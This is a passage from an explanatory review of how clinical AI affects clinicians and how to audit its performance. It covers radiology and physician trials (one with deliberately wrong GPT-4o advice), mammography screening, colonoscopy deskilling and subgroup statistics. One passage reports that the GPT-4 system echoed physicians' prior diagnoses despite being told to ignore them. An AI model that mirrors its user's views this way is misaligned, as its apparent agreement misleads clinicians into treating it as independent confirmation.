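The effect of assistance also varied between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite a secondary analysis of their data, covering 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. When radiologists used the model, the change in their individual average error ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse on a 100-point scale. Without it, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes were modest but not trivial. For the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the change ranged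 from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Some of that spread is due to chance. After correction for this, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict how the model affected their performance. Their accuracy without the model was also a poor predictor.

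That last result depends on measuring radiologists' unaided accuracy and the effect of assistance on separate cases. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of X-rays will look weak without the model and will probably do better on the same X-rays the second time, whether or not the model helps, so weak readers appear to benefit most. The researchers found this pattern when they used the same cases for both measurements, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Earlier studies that reported larger gains for weaker readers may have made the mistake of using the same cases for both.

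So a hospital can't safely use seniority to decide who should see a model's output. It would have to test its own radiologists with the model, on enough cases to tell a real effect from chance.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in a model's output to learn what happens when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

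Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
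|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

Consulting the model was voluntary, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups did so.

The average loss of 14 points covers all six cases, including three in which both groups saw correct advice. If the errors had no effect on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. By the same reasoning, a model that was wrong in one case in ten would lower physicians' scores by only about 3 points on average compared with a model that was never wrong. The trial is better evidence of how much a wrong recommendation can lower scores than of how much a real model would.

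The researchers attribute the result to automation bias, meaning that physicians didn't check the output carefully enough to catch its errors. But people who receive wrong information from a usually reliable source do worse even if they weigh it sensibly. Physicians would also make more mistakes if a textbook had a wrong page, without that being a sign of bias. Comparing correct advice with wrong advice shows that the advice influenced physicians, which it must do to help them.

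To show automation bias, a trial would need to establish that physicians scrutinised the model less than they should have. It could present the same incorrect advice as a colleague's opinion, or add a group with no advice to see which cases physicians could have solved alone. This trial compared only the two kinds of AI advice. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists sometimes did worse with the model even though they gave it too little weight overall, so worse performance with a model does not by itself show that clinicians scrutinised it too little.

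The result is still a concern even if the physicians' trust in the model was sensible. They had the case details and other references, so some may well have missed errors they could have caught. And a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off because the doctor's reasoning was sensible. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Warnings and training might reduce automation bias, whereas if physicians sensibly trust a model that is sometimes wrong, they need a better model or some signal of which answers to doubt.

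### The same model as a first or second opinion

The order in which a clinician and a model give their opinions might also matter. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians and up to six written cases each. The researchers instructed a GPT-4 system to analyse each case, compare its reasoning with the physician's, and criticise both.

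In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Model as second opinion | 82% |
| Model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with either workflow than with ordinary references. The 3-point difference between the workflows was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one. Physicians who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the parts a patient would notice.

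The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, not from a separate group of physicians, so the gain from 75% to 82% includes any benefit of looking at a case again. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how large that benefit was.

Everett and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier trial on the same cases, in which an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' scores. They attribute the difference to the new system's design, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the physicians' experience also differed, as 32% in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

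The average gain also hides some losses. After seeing the second opinion, physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nearly all participants said the model's recommendations had made them more confident.

The physicians influenced the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it gave a second opinion, but in only 3% of cases where it went first, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who takes the model's agreement as independent confirmation would be making the radiologists' second mistake, though the mistake would be more understandable. The p in the formula above also isn't a fixed property of such a model, because its answers depend partly on what the user has already told it.

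### What short trials on written cases cannot show

In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant facts. In a hospital, the physician has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and a model can't make up for a question that nobody asked. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this and add that language models may have an unfair advantage on written cases because their training text contains so many of them.

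Such trials also don't show how often patients would be harmed. A clinician may score lower for making a dangerous diagnosis or for arguing weakly for the right one, and in practice a test result or a colleague might correct the error before treatment. In the wrong-advice trial, the researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong.

Both language-model trials are too small to show which physicians a model helps. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience did not significantly affect scores, but with 70 physicians they could easily have missed a moderate effect. An experiment that lasts about an hour also can't show how physicians change after months of use.

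### Screening trials in routine care

Some of the best evidence on AI assistance in routine care comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps.

The largest of these trials, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in south-west Sweden between 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, after their own reading, switch on marks that showed suspicious areas.

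Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for at least two years to count interval cancers, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that did not detect them (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
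| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

These figures measure the combined performance of the radiologists, the AI and the reading procedure, which is what a screening programme needs to know. The radiologists often overruled the system. It marked about 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them, so the system's output alone would have been a poor guide to how many women were recalled.

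The rise in sensitivity needs cautious interpretation because the counts imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found during follow-up without AI. Finding them early may save lives, since many were small and invasive, but some might never have caused harm. The firmer result is that interval cancers did not increase by more than the trial's 20% margin while radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

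MASAI's results are not broken down by radiologist. Hernström and colleagues pooled the readers, and Gommers and colleagues report sensitivity by the women's age, breast density and type of cancer instead. Sixteen radiologists took part, and all but two had more than five years' experience. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read, which should have spread skilled and less skilled readers across both groups.

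A breakdown by radiologist could matter because sensitivity varies a lot among screening radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation* describes a Swedish study of more than a million mammograms in which average sensitivity was 63% in the lowest quarter of radiologists and 84% in the highest. That gap is three times the difference between MASAI's two groups. The AI in MASAI may have helped every radiologist a little, or some a lot and others not at all. AJMC (2026) notes as a limitation of MASAI that results could differ with less experienced radiologists.

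Even MASAI probably had too few cancers per radiologist to answer the question. If each cancer had been read by two radiologists, each radiologist would have seen only about 50 in the AI group, and the estimate of an individual's sensitivity would be uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way. A useful breakdown would need more cancers per radiologist, which might come from combining trials that use the same procedure.

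*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares MASAI with two screening trials that used different procedures. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the number of cancers detected was about the same (a ratio of 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI. The review's pooled ratio for all three is 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but the reviewers advise against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

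ScreenTrustCAD also offers some evidence on how radiologists respond to the AI's flags. Radiologists discussed flagged mammograms before deciding whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the radiologists may have dismissed more of its doubtful flags than of their own.

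The effect of AI in MASAI may also have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 1.2 times as many cancers as those without it, but over the whole trial the ratio was 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the system and perhaps trusting it more. Subtracting the first group from the total gives a ratio of about 1.6 for the last 26,000 or so women. This ratio is based on only about 150 cancers, so the difference between the earlier and later women could easily be chance.

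## How clinicians change after months of use

If MASAI's radiologists found more cancers later in the trial because they had learned when to trust the AI, that is a change a hospital would want. But clinicians can also stop responding to alerts, start accepting output they should check, or lose some of their ability to work without the model.

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, distinguishes automation bias from complacency (poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails) and deskilling (a decline in what a clinician can do alone). A radiologist who shows automation bias by accepting a model's wrong answer may still read X-rays well without the model, so automation bias is not evidence of deskilling.

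### Why override rates can mislead

Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. A rising rate may mean that staff are ignoring the model, or that they have learned which alerts to dismiss.

| | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wards, first month | 18 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 22% |
| Ward A, sixth month | 17 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 64% |
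| Ward B, sixth month | 7 of 20 | 29 of 80 | 64% |

Nurses on ward A have learned to recognise most false alerts. Those on ward B have alert fatigue and now respond to about a third of both correct and false alerts. To distinguish learning from fatigue, the hospital has to compare how nurses respond to correct alerts with how they respond to false ones. It should judge whether an alert was correct from the patient's condition when the alert arrived, because a correct alert looks false afterwards if a nurse prevents the predicted event.

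Time to action has a similar weakness. If the hospital measures it only for answered alerts, the average can improve when staff stop answering the alerts they used to answer most slowly.

A high override rate can also accompany good results, as it did in MASAI.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied software used at VA hospitals that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Half of the 124 endoscopists surveyed said it gave too many false alerts, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But endoscopists with the software did not remove noticeably more harmless tissue than those without it, which suggests, indirectly, that they dismissed most of the false alerts. The study did not record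 when endoscopists had the software on, so it can't show whether their responses changed over time.

### Unaided colonoscopy at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling also comes from colonoscopy, where endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

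Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations from a period of about three months before the AI arrived with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The study's main result is observational because nobody randomised patients between the two periods, although some reviews call the study a randomised trial.

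The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
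| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average. That could explain why centre 3 fell further than centre 2. It explains the fall in the overall average less well, since the centres were chosen because they belonged to the trial, not because their rates were high.

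The endoscopists seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after.

### Objections to the Polish study

Differences in patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Adjusting for them barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Other differences might explain more, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

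Workload is harder to rule out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

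The AI-assisted examinations give some reason to take this objection seriously. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced, although an earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%. If the endoscopists had got worse only at unaided work, their rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. Either they also got worse at working with AI, or something else, such as workload, lowered both rates.

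Budzyń and colleagues defend the three-month periods by arguing that experienced endoscopists' skills would be unlikely to change for other reasons in so short a time. Osmani doubts that they could lose skill that quickly and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

Habits can change quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These tasks are very different from colonoscopy, but the trials make it more plausible that the endoscopists searched less carefully but had not lost the skill. Either explanation is equally bad for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit is probably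 easier to restore than a skill.

In their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Do earlier trials exaggerate the benefit of AI?

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. If endoscopists in a trial use AI on only some days, deskilling could lower the detection rate in the group without AI. In Poland, AI appeared to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than before AI was introduced.

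The VA study avoids this problem because it compared 42 facilities that received the AI software with 97 that did not, and clinicians at those 97 could not have lost skill by relying on it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

The gain was similar regardless of an endoscopist's starting rate, specialty, sex or experience. Among those who started below a 40% benchmark, 55% reached it at facilities with AI, compared with 20% at facilities without it. Because some improved without AI, a hospital that looked only at its weakest endoscopists before and after adopting it would overestimate the benefit.

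Dominitz and colleagues did not test the endoscopists without AI after they had used it, and describe the effect on their unaided skill as undetermined. That effect will now be harder to determine, because the VA has decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which leaves no comparison group.

### Later studies that found no deskilling

A Norwegian trial measured how well endoscopists performed after they had stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

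| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they used it. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

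The less experienced group gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would not detect a similar loss.

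*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, its endoscopists worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection rate did not decline. However, general improvement over the three years could have hidden some deskilling.

Endoscopists in that study found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. If the patients in both sets of rooms were equally likely to have cancer, endoscopists with AI must have missed more than half of the cancers. That seems implausible, and undetected differences between the patients may be a better explanation. The much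 larger VA study found no significant difference in cancer detection.

### Three kinds of skill loss

In 2025 Berzin, in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, an essay with Eric Topol, distinguished deskilling from two other risks. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines all three:

- Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a clinician already has.
- Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work through which a trainee would have learned it.
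- Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from a model's errors or biases.

Only deskilling has direct evidence from clinical practice, and that evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion* rates the Polish result as a "signal", its label for claims that rest on a single study or on designs open to confounding. Scientific American reports a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills, but these figures don't measure whether anyone has lost them.

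Never-skilling is still mostly a hypothesis. Cottingham (2026) suggests it could happen if trainees never practise reasoning for themselves, never learn when to check a model's output, or stop noticing their own uncertainty. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists did not get worse, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not beginners. Testing for never-skilling would require comparing the unaided performance of beginners who trained with AI and beginners who trained without it.

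As evidence of mis-skilling, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This is evidence of automation bias, but mis-skilling also requires the error to persist once the advice is gone. Researchers could test this by giving physicians written cases for several weeks, with the same error planted in a model's advice, then checking whether they make that error on new cases without the model.

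### Measuring clinicians with and without the model

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose judging AI by how much it changes what a user can do. They define its utility as the user's capability after using it minus their capability before. The baseline can be either the user's performance before the AI arrived or their unaided performance now, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In Poland, the figures fit together like this:

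Overall change = change in unaided performance + current benefit of AI

25.3% − 28.4% = (22.4% − 28.4%) + (25.3% − 22.4%)

−3.1 points = −6.0 points + 2.9 points

Unaided performance had fallen by 6.0 points, which would matter whenever the system was unavailable or wrong. A trial that began after the AI arrived would miss this fall and show only the gain of 2.9 points from using the AI. A hospital would also miss it if it compared its results before AI with its results using AI, because that comparison would show only a loss of 3.1 points.

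A hospital therefore needs to measure how clinicians perform without the model before it arrives, then keep measuring how they perform both with and without it. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing the two separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They argue that losing some unaided skill is not necessarily harmful if clinicians use the attention the AI frees up well, for example to inspect more of the bowel, and can still cope when the AI fails.

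Testing the model without clinicians shows whether a change in performance comes from the clinicians or the software. This is hard in colonoscopy because the AI can't steer the camera. But a hospital could later run the AI on video from examinations done without it and count the polyps it marks that the endoscopist missed. If detection falls and the AI marks few missed polyps, the endoscopists may be failing to bring polyps into view, or the patients may have fewer polyps.

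Results for individual clinicians are rarely precise enough to be useful. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in one endoscopist's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a centre would need about 820 examinations in each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 examinations each before the AI was introduced and 34 unaided examinations each afterwards. Grouping clinicians by experience, profession or ward provides more data, but results from small groups can still mislead. In Poland, the detection rate fell by 15.1 points among female endoscopists and 2.9 points among male ones. But there were only five women, and their rate had started much higher than the men's, with both groups ending at 22.4%.

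Testing clinicians without AI can also harm patients. If the VA's results apply elsewhere, endoscopists would find adenomas in about five fewer patients for every 100 they examined with the AI off. Simulations and recorded cases avoid that harm, but they don't show how carefully endoscopists search at the end of a long day.

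## Methods for measuring performance in small or unknown subgroups

Chance has a large effect on performance measured in a small subgroup. If a model catches 16 of 20 cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 400 of 500, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%. At the 2.5% prevalence of Stanford's deterioration alert, a subgroup needs about 800 patients to include 20 cases and 20,000 to include 500.

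The usual formulas can also fail for very small groups. If every case in a group happens to score higher than every non-case, the AUROC is 1, and the standard method gives a confidence interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The toolbox *meval* uses a different formula for such groups and for any group of up to 50 patients.

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for bias in how patients were selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using people's ratings of chatbot answers. They sampled at about twice the usual rate from answers that users had rejected, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A hospital would have the same problem if it checked a model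 only on patients whose care had prompted a complaint.

### The smallest gap an audit can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. For two groups with n cases each and a sensitivity of about p, the smallest gap that meets this standard is roughly:

Smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

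| Cases in each group | Smallest detectable gap at a sensitivity of about 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 35 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 500 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

Enlarging only one of the groups doesn't help much. With 20 cases in one group and 500 in the other, the smallest detectable gap is still about 26 points. An audit of that size could easily miss a 15-point gap and report no significant difference.

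Researchers can calculate in advance how many patients they need. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes an approach in which they choose a target width for each measure's confidence interval, calculate the sample size required for each measure, and use the largest. They can also set targets for minority subgroups. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points requires about 250 cases, which at Stanford's prevalence means about 10,000 patients in each subgroup.

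### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests many groups will probably find a gap somewhere by chance. If a model works equally well in 20 groups and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%.

Several standard corrections reduce this risk. Suppose an auditor tests five groups, A to E, and gets p values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30.

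| Method | Rule | Significant groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each p value must be below 0.05 | A, B, C, D |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the last p value in the ordered list that is at most its position × 0.05 ÷ 5, and accept it and all smaller ones | A, B, C |
| Holm–Bonferroni | The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 5, the next below 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on until one fails | A, B |
| Bonferroni | Each p value must be below 0.05 ÷ 5 | A |

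The two Bonferroni methods keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits exploratory analyses whose findings will be checked later. All three reduce statistical power. With 20 tests, the plain Bonferroni correction makes the smallest detectable gap nearly 40% larger.

Chance also inflates summary measures of inequality. If ten groups all have a true sensitivity of 80% and each has 20 cases, the gap between the best and worst groups will average about 27 points. With 500 cases each, the average gap is still 5 to 6 points. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that the best-minus-worst gap and several similar measures all have this upward bias. They recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. When they applied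 this correction to a real dataset on income, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

*meval* implements many of these precautions in software. It sets a minimum group size, applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction and compares each group with one other group instead of testing every pair, which would take 190 tests for 20 groups. It also warns against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. However, its choice of comparison group can mislead. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, so a model that performs worse for all women will appear to have a problem specific to young women.

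The toolbox's chest X-ray example also shows how low statistical power can mislead. At a shared threshold, specificity for the "no finding" label differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The researchers suggest that the model ranks patients about equally well in each group and that the shared threshold causes the gap in specificity. They may be right, but the test set had only about 35 X-rays with no finding per racial group, so an AUROC of about 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way. Specificity was easier to test because it depends on the X-rays with a finding, and there were far more of those.

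### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, makes estimates for small groups more stable by drawing them towards the overall result. In its simplest form:

Pooled estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × overall result

w = V ÷ (V + S)

V is the variance of the groups' true values, which a statistical model estimates from the data, and S is the sampling variance of the group's own result. As a group gets larger, S falls and the group's own result gets more weight.

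Suppose overall sensitivity is 80%, true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, and one group's measured sensitivity is 60%.

| Cases in the group | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 75% |
| 500 | 89% | 62% |

For a group of 20 cases whose true sensitivity is the average 80%, partial pooling cuts the typical error from 9 points to 2. But if the group's true sensitivity is 60%, pooling raises the typical error from 11 points to 15, and the pooled estimate will nearly always be too high. In this example, pooling reduces the typical error for groups within about 13 points of the average and increases it for the others. Few groups should be further out than that if the 5-point spread is right, but they are the ones auditors most need to find. Auditors who use partial pooling should therefore also report each group's own result.

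A better shared model reduces this problem. It can draw the estimate for older Hispanic women towards the results for older people, Hispanic people and women, rather than towards the overall result. Kawano and colleagues caution that a wrong shared model does the most damage to estimates for the smallest groups, because those estimates rely on it most.

Shrinkage is well established elsewhere in medicine. *Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure* describes how Medicare's Hospital Compare programme shrinks the estimated death rates of hospitals with few patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers its use in clinical trials, where people tend to read too much into the most extreme subgroup results.

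### Groups defined by several traits

Subgroups shrink quickly when auditors combine traits. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts hospital readmission for people with diabetes. In a sample of 5,000 patients, 620 were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients.

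The researchers drew repeated samples from 73,988 admissions to compare estimates from each sample with results in the full data. They tested two standard forms of partial pooling and their own method, a regression that estimates each group's performance from sex, age, race and clinical differences. All three were much more accurate than using each group's own result, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

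Even so, they detected no variation between groups in AUROC, PPV or the share of missed cases. For missed cases, Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small, not that the model performs equally well in every group.

Comparing patients by one trait at a time can hide a large gap between groups defined by a combination of traits. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) tested a model that predicts which people with glaucoma will soon need surgery.

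| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White patients | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| Both | 72% | 56% | |

Sensitivity differed by 8 points between the races and by about 17 between the sexes, but by 33 between white women and white men. The four race-and-sex groups had only 130 to 247 people each. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest sensitivity.

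The researchers also shuffled people between groups at random and found that the model's disparities were consistent with chance. They advise caution because this test can miss real unfairness when race and sex are only weakly related to the outcome. A simple comparison of white women and white men, with the same assumption about surgery rates, suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the whole 33-point difference, and a larger sample would settle the question.

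### Stress-testing an audit

An audit can also fail without anyone noticing. *KAISEN* tested each part of its audit pipeline on simulated patients, for whom the researchers knew the true disparities. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each and compared groups on 15 traits. Their main measure was the larger of the gaps between groups in sensitivity and in the share of non-cases who get a false alarm.

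| Trait | Average gap | Cases in smallest group | Estimated smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
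| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | Not tested |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security but was significant in fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had so few cases. The gap for age was never significant, but the audit could not have reliably detected a gap of that size. For race and insurance combined, the smallest detectable gap was over 100 points, which exceeds the largest possible gap. The researchers recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result, so that readers can tell whether there was no gap or too few patients to know.

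Their estimates of that limit seem too pessimistic, though. The gap for disability was well below its estimated limit but still significant in all 16 diseases. One reason may be that the formula assumes both groups are as small as the smallest one. Another is that the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts.

The pipeline's diagnostic step is meant to distinguish disparities caused by the model from those caused by wrong labels. It was right in all 144 cases when the researchers specified which inputs carried the bias. In 48 runs with a biased model, they specified unrelated inputs instead. The step never identified the model as the cause, reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs, and gave no indication in its output that it had failed.

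The researchers also tested two remedies on the insurance groups. Recalibrating the model separately for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Adding a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48, from 51 points to 22 on average. An auditor who checked only calibration could therefore wrongly conclude that recalibration had made the error rates more equal.

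The last step, a drift monitor, missed 8 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms. Seven of the misses came from one simulated cohort and all the false alarms came from another, so an alarm setting that suits one population may not suit the next. All these numbers come from simulated patients and don't measure how large such gaps are in real hospitals.

### Searching for groups with AFISP

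The methods so far need someone to name the groups. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by looking through a model's errors, but few hospitals can do that for every model. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe an algorithm called AFISP that searches for groups in tables of patient data:

1. The auditor chooses the features that may define a group, such as age, illnesses and how the patient was admitted.
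2. The algorithm uses those features to estimate where the model's errors are largest, and collects the worst 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of patients.
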